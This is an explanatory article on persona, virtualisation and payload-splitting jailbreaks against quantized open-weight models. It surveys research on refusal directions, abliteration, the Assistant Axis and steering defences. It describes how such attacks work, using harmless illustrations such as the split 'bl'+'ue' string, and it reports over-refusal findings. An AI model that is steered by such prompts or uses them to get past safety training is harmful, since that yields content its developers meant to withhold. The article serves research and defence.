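# Persona, virtualisation and payload-splitting jailbreaks against quantized open-weight models

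## Open-weight models, quantization and refusal

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training. Some developers, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights on their own servers and let users send requests to the model. Others release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download and run. Late in 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking.

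Developers generally put a model through safety training before they release it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe, which includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate replies that people wrote, followed by preference methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for the kind of reply that people prefer, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. Much of this training teaches refusal. If a user asks Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, how to break into someone's house, it replies that it cannot fulfil the request. Models can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model may decline to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because the question resembles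 a violent one.

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse. Several long-known kinds use only wording. A persona attack assigns the model a character said to lack its usual limits. Virtualisation places the request inside an invented setting, such as a story or a simulated computer system, which the user may build up over several messages. Payload splitting divides the request into parts that look harmless alone and has the model reassemble them.

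Researchers score a jailbreak by trying it on a set of harmful requests and reporting the attack success rate, the share of requests with which the model complies. They label each reply as refusal or compliance by hand, by checking it for telltale phrases or by using another language model. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful instructions and judged the replies with GPT-4, so an attack that drew harmful replies to 33 of them would score 10%. The score depends on the requests and the judging method as well as on the attack.

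People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware seldom run the version its developer evaluated. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies, often made by a third party. It is an open question how far these copies still refuse what the originals refuse, and whether they resist the same jailbreaks.

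### How quantization works

Quantization means storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and that version is the full-precision original. A build is a quantized copy of the original, made with a specific method and bit width.

The simplest method rounds a group of weights using one shared scale. Take four weights: 0.12, −0.40, 0.07 and 0.31. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, which is enough for the integers from −7 to 7. The largest weight, ignoring signs, is 0.40, so the scale is 0.40/7, or about 0.057, and −0.40 lands exactly on −7. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding to the nearest integer gives 2, −7, 1 and 5. The file keeps those integers and one copy of the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies them back together, and the restored weights differ slightly from the originals:

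| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.100 | 2 | 0.114 | −0.006 |
| −0.40 | −7.000 | −7 | −0.400 | 0.000 |
| 0.07 | 1.225 | 1 | 0.057 | −0.013 |
| 0.31 | 5.425 | 5 | 0.286 | −0.024 |

No error here can exceed half a step, about 0.029. With fewer bits, the steps get wider. If the same four weights could be stored only as −1, 0 or 1, the scale would be 0.40 and they would be restored as 0, −0.40, 0 and 0.40, so two of the four would become zero. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026), each bit removed quadruples the variance of the error, to a first approximation. A single unusually large weight also increases the error, because it widens the steps for all the weights that share its scale. Practical formats therefore divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale.

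The scaling factors in a quantized model also take up space. In Q4_0, one of the older 4-bit formats, every 32 weights share one scaling factor. The integers for those weights take 128 bits and the scaling factor takes 16, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. Average bits per weight, including the scaling factors, is the fairest measure of how much a build compresses a model.

Q4_0 belongs to llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary processors as well as graphics cards. Its file format, GGUF, supports many quantization levels. In a level's name, the number after the Q gives the nominal bit width. A K marks a newer family that, as Kurt explains, groups weights into super-blocks of 256, splits each into smaller groups, and often compresses the scales of those groups. The final S, M or L stands for small, medium or large. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize*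 lists sizes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes (GB). Q4_K_M, a popular level, uses 4.89 bits per weight and reduces this to about 4.9 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

| Level | Bits per weight | Size of Llama-3.1-8B (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| F16 (the original) | 16.00 | 16.1 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.5 |
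| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.6 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.9 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 3.2 |

The number in a quantized build's name is lower than the average number of bits it uses per weight. Q2_K uses more than three, partly because a build can keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide recommends mixing precisions this way because it can substantially reduce error while only slightly increasing size. The average also varies between models. Kaya reports 5.00 bits per weight for Q4_K_M builds of models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

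Two other common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, typically produce 4-bit builds and use sample text to choose the rounding. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on the sample changes as little as possible. AWQ uses the sample to find the weights that matter most to the model's computation, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Sample text no longer clearly separates these methods from GGUF, because llama.cpp can also use it to weight its rounding, and *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that llama.cpp's quantization tools now include techniques from both GPTQ and AWQ. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ builds had the same 4.50 bits per weight as a build made by plain rounding, so two builds of equal size can have quite different errors.

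Anyone with the original files can make a GGUF build with a single command, and a small number of volunteers do so on a large scale. Most of their output is on Hugging Face, a hosting site that the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. The site has more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) profiles some of the accounts that convert models there. One team takes public requests, which have produced about 3,000 discussion threads. A student developer's account holds more than 26,000 models, and a community of about 4,000 members converts models for Apple's chips. Many users never visit the site, because programs such as Ollama download and start a ready-made build in one step.

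### Two findings about refusal

Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight, so its effect on refusal depends on how a model produces refusals. Two findings from 2024 have shaped most later work on this.

The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether it will be a refusal. Refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases. Qi and colleagues tested 330 harmful instructions and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then forced the base versions of these models, which have had no safety training, to begin their replies with a stock refusal. Base Llama-2-7B normally gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when the reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced base Gemma's rate from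 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has learned only to open with the right words can therefore look almost as safe as one with full safety training.

Safety-trained models seem to rely on the shortcut of opening with a refusal. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that a base model and its safety-trained version assign to each token of the same harmful answers. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. As the researchers fixed more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer in place, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. They attribute this to how the models are trained. Human-written example replies do not begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what would follow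 one.

The first-token finding is a fair description of models with standard training, but a poorer guide to models whose developers have trained against this effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of training and measured how strongly it suppressed harmful text at each position of a reply. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The staged models also resisted forced openings better.

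The second finding concerns a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes, one list for every token in a prompt. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations for harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is an arrow pointing from "harmless" towards "harmful", and it controlled refusal in all 13 chat models they studied, the largest with 72 billion weights.

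They showed this by erasing the direction in some tests and adding it in others. To erase it, they removed the part of every activation that lies along it. In two dimensions, if the refusal direction were the horizontal axis, an activation of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). With the direction erased, the models answered harmful requests that they had almost always refused before. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

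Later work has complicated this picture without overturning it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined eleven sets of prompts, including harmful requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Each set gave a different direction, and some were nearly perpendicular to each other. Yet pushing a model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect, as models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time on the sets unrelated to safety. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises evidence that a model's activations can represent a request as harmful even while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. This suggests that a jailbreak can succeed without hiding the harm from the model.

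The two findings fit together reasonably well. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction at the token positions between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. If refusal depends on a narrow signal there, even small rounding errors might change the outcome in borderline cases, though neither finding shows whether they would make refusal more or less likely.

### Who the attacker is

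A company that hosts a model can defend against jailbreaks by filtering requests and replies, watching for patterns of misuse and closing accounts. A local copy of an open-weight model usually runs without the provider's filters, and the developer can't see how people use it. Unless whoever runs the copy adds filters, the refusals trained into the weights are the only defence against harmful requests.

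The main objection to studying jailbreaks on such copies is that whoever holds the weights can remove those refusals outright, for example with a little further training. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, six steps of training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. Abliteration needs no harmful answers to train on. It edits the weights so that the model can no longer write the refusal direction into its activations, which makes the erasure that Arditi and colleagues performed permanent. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can copy, quantize and share.

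Jailbreaking a model with prompts can take much longer than removing its refusals by abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security firm Mindgard took a week to jailbreak Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using only its instructions and conversation. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times account published in The Irish Times, describes how reporters used Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration, to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

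The tool Heretic has increased the number of models published with their safety behaviour removed since its release in late 2025. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed this behaviour, by abliteration or otherwise. Producers published about 89 of them a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. By early 2026, Heretic accounted for 54% of new ones. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies for the period from January 2024 to March 2026, and most of the copies were in formats such as GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. Quantization is thus part of how these models spread, and taking down an original does not remove the copies.

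The number of abliterated models has also grown. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported more than 6,000 on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated". Heretic's creator told the Financial Times that models made with the tool had been downloaded 13 million times.

These totals are rough and not directly comparable. A search term picks up copies as well as originals. 10a Labs used a language model to sort its results and did not check the sorting against human labels. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used a different detection method and found 11,598 uncensored models among about 700,000. The growth since late 2025 is still clear, and users no longer need their own copy of the weights. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored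 AI models* describes a company that offers such models through a web browser.

A jailbreak prompt that works on a local build adds little for someone with their own computer, who could already get harmful text more directly. Studies that present such prompts as a new danger from local models overstate the risk.

However, many people who use an open-weight model do not have direct access to its weights. A company may run a model on its own server behind a customer-service chat, a university may offer one to students on a shared machine, and an app maker may ship one inside a phone app. Huang counts more than 200,000 companies that use Hugging Face to find, adapt and deploy models. In such settings the user has only a text box, so a prompt is the only means of attack. The phone app is a partial exception, because the model file is on the user's device and someone with enough skill may be able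 to extract it. A determined user could download an abliterated model instead, but it would not have the deployed assistant's access to customer records or other tools, and the operator is still responsible for what its own assistant writes.

Jailbreak prompts can also test a quantized copy, whoever holds it. Kaya acknowledges that forcing the first words of a reply is not a realistic attack on local weights, because their holder has easier options, and uses it to measure how easily a build stops refusing compared with its original. Such tests are rare, since people usually check only the capability of a 4-bit copy. That check can mislead. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports builds that scored as well as their originals on quality but refused far less. Plain harmful questions may miss a smaller change in refusal, because both versions refuse nearly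 all of them. Jailbreaks put more requests near the point where a model could either refuse or comply, which makes a difference between the two versions easier to see.

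## Persona attacks and virtualisation

A persona attack asks the model to answer as a character, while virtualisation asks it to answer within a fictional setting. Suppose a museum instructs its chat assistant never to name the colour blue, and the assistant refuses to tell a visitor the colour of a clear sky. In a persona attack, the visitor asks the assistant to play Marta, a retired painter who names every colour she sees, and then asks Marta the same question. In virtualisation, the visitor asks for a story set in a paint shop where every tin has a printed label, and then asks what the label says on the tin that matches the sky. The setting calls for the answer, so the story doesn't need a character with Marta's habit.

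Either way, the assistant now has two instructions that it can't follow together. Naming the colour breaks the rule, and refusing to name it breaks the role or the story. The techniques can also be combined by having Marta work in the paint shop and read the labels aloud. In a real jailbreak, the conflict is between an instruction and a trained behaviour, because a safety-trained model's refusals come from its weights, whereas the museum's rule is part of the prompt.

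Researchers do not all use the term "persona jailbreaking" in the same way. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the gradual reversal of a model's assigned personality, which need not involve a harmful request.

### The virtual machine analogy

The name virtualisation comes from computer security. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* that a model that follows instructions well resembles an ordinary computer, so old attacks on computers should have counterparts in prompts. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a whole computer. Software inside it runs as if on its own machine, but the real computer, called the host, carries out every step. Attackers have used virtual machines to get malicious code past a host's defences, for example by embedding one in an image file sent to an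 iPhone.

In the language-model version, the model is the host and the invented scenario is the virtual machine. The scenario is fictional, but the user can still use the text it produces, just as they could copy and send a letter written by a character in a novel. Kang and colleagues used several prompts to "boot" the model into a new state, as a virtual machine must boot before it can run anything. The museum visitor might first ask for a description of the paint shop, then ask what the shopkeeper is doing today, and ask about the label only after these harmless messages have established the story.

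The analogy is loose because a language model has no fixed boundary like the one between a virtual machine's software and its host. The story and the request are part of the same text and pass through the same weights, so "booting" is just a name for the effect of earlier text on later text. This objection doesn't undermine Kang and colleagues' practical conclusion that a filter that inspects only the prompt has limited power. They reason that, in general, nobody can predict what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it.

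They tested their attacks on OpenAI's services as they were around the start of 2023. They wrote 25 scenarios, five for each of five malicious uses of generated text. OpenAI had three defences: a filter on prompts, a filter on replies, and training that led the model to give useless answers to malicious requests. An attack counted as a success only if it triggered none of them. The table gives the share of scenarios that succeeded. Obfuscation here means misspelling or replacing telltale words, and astroturfing means posting fake endorsements.

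| Attack | Hate speech | Conspiracy theories | Phishing | Scams | Product astroturfing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Obfuscation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payload splitting | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Virtualisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Virtualisation's 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because 13 of the 25 scenarios, including every scam and every fake endorsement, already passed without any attack. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have considered those uses malicious. Only the other 12 scenarios can show whether an attack helped: five on hate speech, five on conspiracy theories and two on phishing. A technique that works 80% of the time would succeed on all 12 about 7% of the time. Scenarios of the same kind also shared a template, so the 12 were not independent trials, and the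 researchers allowed themselves up to nine attempts at writing each prompt.

Misspelling a few words worked exactly as well as building a fictional world. This suggests that the filters were easy to fool and leaves open whether the fictional setting affected the model itself. The published results do not separate the effects of the three defences, two of which are filters that local copies usually lack. OpenAI blocked many of the specific prompts after the researchers reported them in January 2023, although modified versions still worked. The experiment shows that virtualisation could get past a hosted service of that time, but it is weak evidence about refusals trained into weights.

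### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations of why such prompts work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak makes them conflict, so that a refusal would go against the model's training in prediction and instruction-following. The paper applies this explanation to DAN, a widely shared role-play prompt. DAN exploits instruction-following by giving dense instructions on how to play a character. It also exploits text prediction by asking for replies that open with the character's name, because a line of dialogue that begins with a name normally continues in that character's voice.

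They tested this by changing the instructions and measuring the success rate on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked directly, 22% when told to begin its reply with an eager acceptance, and 6% when told to begin with only "Hello!". Forbidding common refusal phrases raised the rate to 25%, and reversing those rules lowered it to 0%. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text. However, the sample is small, and the difference between 22% and 6% is seven answers against two. The result also fits the later finding by Qi and colleagues that the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses.

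The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, is far broader than safety training, so a model can have skills that its safety training never covered. The clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful requests when both request and reply were in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mainly because it could not read the encoding. Virtualisation might exploit the same gap if safety training contains many plain harmful questions but few set inside an imaginary computer or a novel.

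Role-play prompts had very uneven results in these tests. One popular prompt, known as AIM, succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. A drawback of this training was that Claude refused even a harmless control request when it came inside one of these prompts. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked on Claude.

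Claude's resistance to known role-play prompts in the earlier test did not rule out persona attacks on Claude 2. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of persona prompts. They reported harmful replies 42.5% of the time from GPT-4, against 0.23% without a persona, and 61.0% of the time from Claude 2. The two Claude tests used different prompts and model versions, so their results do not measure the same thing. The results are consistent with training that covered familiar role-play prompts but did not extend to new ones, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

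Where the persona appears in the prompt can matter as much as its wording. In tests on GPT-4, the Evil Confidant persona prompt never worked as a user message but worked on 53% of requests when it was in the system prompt, the instructions an operator writes before the conversation starts. People who run their own copy of a model, unlike a company's customers, write the system prompt themselves.

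Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of the models they tested, and they describe their confirmation of both explanations as indirect. The explanations also overlap, since a fictional frame brings instructions that compete with refusal and may also be unlike anything in the safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes framings such as "for educational purposes" under competing objectives, but uses mismatched generalisation to explain why combining several techniques should work when each fails alone. When the same prompt fits both explanations, researchers can't tell from its success rate which one is right, so later researchers turned to activations.

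### The Assistant as a region of activation space

A newer explanation is based on the characters a model learns to write during pretraining, when it learns to continue text by novelists, forum users, villains and saints. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character. They credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how complete it is. On this view, a persona attack works by calling up a different character who would not refuse.

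Researchers can look for the Assistant persona directly in the activations of open-weight models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. They averaged each character's activations into a single point, then looked for the direction along which the points varied most. In all three models, bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures lay at one end of this direction, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's default voice lay almost at the professional end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme characters are at 0 and 1.

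The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played characters. This direction points from role-play in general towards the Assistant. They found a similar direction in a version of Gemma not yet trained as an assistant, which supports the idea that later training selects a character instead of creating one.

To connect the axis to jailbreaks, they took 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and harmful questions from the data of Shah and colleagues. The three models gave harmful replies to 65.3% to 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions alone. The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations during generation. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies. Refusals rose only slightly, because the model usually still engaged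 with the question but gave a harmless answer. For instance, when asked in the voice of an extremist how to disrupt a polluting company, a steered Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Adding the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, by contrast, makes a model decline.

A gentler version of steering acts only when the model strays. Lu and colleagues call it activation capping, and it replaces an activation *h* with

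*h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length one, and *τ* is a floor. If the axis were horizontal and the floor were 2, an activation of (−1, 4) would become (2, 4), while (3, 4) would stay where it was. Capping eight layers of Qwen or sixteen of Llama cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) later obtained a similar steering result independently in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They translated the old AIM prompt and 315 harmful requests into nine languages and gave them to Qwen3-32B. The model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering away also had only a small effect in Lu and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason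 is that the jailbreak has already moved the model most of the way in that direction.

Yoo and colleagues also extracted the axis separately in 31 languages and found that its direction varies widely. The Spanish axis has a cosine similarity of 0.911 with the English one (1 means identical direction), compared with 0.378 for Swahili. In languages with little text on the web, the model's default state lay closer to the role-playing end. If that is right, a persona attack in such a language needs to shift the model less, which would fit the higher jailbreak rates other researchers have reported in those languages.

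Distance from the Assistant partly predicts whether a persona will produce harmful replies. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles lay at similar distances, yet the demon gave more harmful replies. Leaving the Assistant's region seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and the character then determines how likely it is.

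Other results suggest more caution about the axis. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied how Qwen 3 32B drifts from its usual manner over long coding sessions. Steering at one layer moved the activations back towards the Assistant, but a judge's scores of the model's behaviour did not recover. The study did not measure harmful compliance, so it does not contradict the jailbreak results, but it shows that a model's position on the axis can change without its behaviour changing. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that successful persona jailbreaks strongly activate an "evil" direction while failed direct requests do not. But the models in that experiment had been fine-tuned to have an evil character, and the comparison varies both the presence of a persona and the success of the attack.

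The axis also gives a reason to doubt the "boot" analogy, which implies that a role persists once started, as a computer stays on until someone shuts it down. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. In one conversation, they told Qwen to be a broker of inside information. It began far from the Assistant and consistently answered unethical questions. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, it drifted back, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. This suggests that an invented role has to be renewed. A user who builds one over several messages may succeed because each message renews it, rather than because the first few put the model into a lasting state.

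### Where the explanations disagree

These accounts differ on whether a model still detects the harm in a request. In its simplest form, mismatched generalisation implies that it does not, because the unfamiliar setting keeps the model from recognising the harm. A persona or a competing instruction, however, could change the reply even if the model still detects the harm.

The evidence favours the view that models still recognise harm in role-play prompts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) documents a pattern in which a jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal but not the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) found this pattern for DAN, but also found that an attack disguising the request as a programming task suppressed both signals and made harmful prompts look much like harmless ones. The simple form of mismatched generalisation may therefore explain disguised requests but not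 personas. A weaker form could still hold for personas if the model recognises harm in an unfamiliar setting but has never learned to refuse there.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran the most detailed test, in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, on four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This difference, or contrast, measures how clearly the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They then placed the requests inside four role-play prompts and measured how much of the original contrast remained. A score of 1 means the contrast was as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means it had vanished.

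In the later layers of three of the models, when role-play overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the last few tokens before the reply. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score at those last tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The distinction between harmful and harmless is therefore still present at the words of the request but barely present just before the reply, where Arditi and colleagues had looked for the refusal direction.

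When Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations at that point to add back the missing contrast, some settings restored every refusal that role-play had overturned. They treat this result as exploratory because they used the same requests to compute the edit and to test it. In later tests on separate requests, similar edits still reduced harmful compliance, but they could also make the models refuse many harmless requests. One edit raised such refusals by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

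Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario, and a closing set of task and output instructions, and tested all eight combinations. The results bear directly on the difference between persona attacks and virtualisation. On average, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by a further 12.4 points.

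These figures support the competing-objectives explanation, since the largest gain came from plain instructions about what to produce. They also suggest that the setting matters more than the character, though the design probably understates the persona's effect. The persona was added last, when compliance was already high and had less room to rise. The four prompts also used respectable roles, in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis. A character defined by ignoring rules might have had a larger effect.

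Those respectable roles are hard for the persona-region account to explain. Researchers and analysts are among the characters that Lu and colleagues found close to the Assistant, so playing one should not move a model far along the axis. Yet the role-play prompts reduced refusal rates for harmful requests from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, depending on the model and the set of requests. (For three of the four models, the comparison also removed a standard system prompt, which may account for part of the drop.) A role-play jailbreak can apparently succeed without moving the model far from its default character. This inference is indirect because the two groups used different models. Measuring the models' positions along the axis under these four prompts would test it.

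It is less clear how the scenario affects the model internally. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers identified three attention heads, components that carry information from one token position to another, that strongly affected harmful compliance. Replacing the heads' outputs with those recorded without the scenario lowered compliance by 56.2 points. These heads may distinguish acting out an activity from analysing it, which would explain why an invented setting is effective, but the researchers could not confirm this. Swapping the heads' outputs between prompts with the two kinds of instruction lowered harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points, but swapping them between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance.

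The persona-region account also does not easily explain jailbreaks that involve no character. Some attacks append near-gibberish strings found by automated search, and Marks and colleagues accept that no plausible character would be more willing to help because of them. They respond that such strings corrupt the model's rendering of the Assistant without replacing it. That may be true, but a theory that allows for both replacement and corruption is hard to refute. The account is more useful for explaining persona attacks than jailbreaks in general.

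A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give harmful help. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports that automatically generated persona prompts cut refusal rates by 50–70% in several models, but that the prompts used alone hardly raised the share of replies that a judge considered harmful. This fits the contrast between angel and demon, since a model can leave the Assistant's role for a character who is evasive or merely polite. A study that counts only refusals can therefore greatly overstate what a persona attack achieves.

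The two automated studies, by Shah et al. and Zhang et al., tested full-size models. Neither compared a model with its quantized version, so their results do not show whether quantization makes a persona more or less effective.

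## Payload splitting

Kang and colleagues use a harmless request to show how a model reassembles a split prompt. They assign "Write a Twitter thread" to *b* and "on inflation" to *a*, then instruct the model to write down *b* + *a* and answer the result. ChatGPT wrote out the joined sentence and then produced a thread on inflation, although neither piece contains the full request.

To do this, the model has to remember which text belongs to which name (variable assignment), join the pieces in the stated order (string joining), and follow the steps in sequence, so that it answers the joined sentence instead of stopping once it has written it. Kang and colleagues also showed that ChatGPT could branch, by telling it to join one pair of strings if a certain word appeared and another pair if not, but simple splitting doesn't require branching.

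These are ordinary parts of following instructions, so a developer can't remove them without making the model less useful. Kang and colleagues compare them to the "gadgets" in return-oriented programming, an attack in which an intruder chains short pieces of code already in a computer's memory.

The word "payload" comes from malware, where it means the part of a program that does the damage. Some security software looks for known patterns of malicious code, so an attacker can split the payload into parts that match no known pattern and join them on the target machine. Attackers have also long placed malicious code in memory meant for data and then made the computer run it. The inflation prompt has the same structure, because the quoted text is only data until the last step turns it into an instruction.

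The malware analogy fails at reassembly. A computer runs the assembled malware, but a language model can still refuse the assembled request, because it processes that request with the same weights that produce its refusals.

### One prompt, several messages or several conversations

Kang and colleagues split sentences into phrases, while Wei and colleagues split single words. Wei and colleagues' harmless demonstration breaks "Galilean" into three fragments in a question about Jupiter's moons. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper on a prompt-hacking competition, defines payload splitting as dividing the input into parts and getting the model to combine and use them. It lists "token smuggling" and "fragmentation concatenation attack" as other names for the technique.

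*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) also classes any jailbreak that distributes harm over multiple prompts as payload splitting. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) uses a similarly broad definition. In its example, a job applicant scatters fragments of an instruction through a résumé, and a screening model combines them when it summarises the document.

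The broad definition of payload splitting groups together attacks that work differently. In a single prompt, the model receives all the pieces, and an explicit instruction to join them, before it starts to reply. Over several messages, the model replies between the pieces, its replies become part of the context, and the user can adjust the next message accordingly. A result for multi-turn attacks therefore may not hold for splitting within one prompt. If no message tells the model to join the pieces, the attack is also hard to distinguish from virtualisation, which often builds up a setting gradually.

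A user can also put the pieces in separate conversations and join the answers by hand. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call these mosaic prompts and give the example of a harmful program made of functions that look ordinary individually. This is a different problem from payload splitting because the model never reassembles the request, so no single conversation contains anything harmful that could trigger a refusal or a filter. The user needs to know how the parts fit together, but Glukhov and colleagues note that the model might supply that too.

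### Filters and refusals

Splitting can defeat two defences: a filter on messages and the model's own adherence to its rules. In the earlier museum examples, the assistant must never name the colour blue. If the museum adds a filter that blocks any message containing the word "blue", a visitor can define *x* as "bl" and *y* as "ue", then ask which paintings are mostly *x* + *y*. The filter lets this message through because the word never appears in it. The assistant then has to join the fragments to understand the question, and it may still notice that the answer would break its rule.

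The model may still refuse a split request that has passed the filter. A local build usually has no filter, so splitting helps there only if the model reassembles the request and then fails to refuse it.

Kang and colleagues' results are mainly evidence about the first defence. Their splitting prompts got through in 11 of the 12 scenarios that OpenAI's defences normally stopped. The filter caught one further prompt when a telltale term appeared whole inside one of the pieces. That prompt passed only after the researchers also disguised some of the terms, which shows how much the result depended on surface wording. Their published splitting prompts also asked what an imaginary model with no filtering would reply, so part of the effect may come from the fiction.

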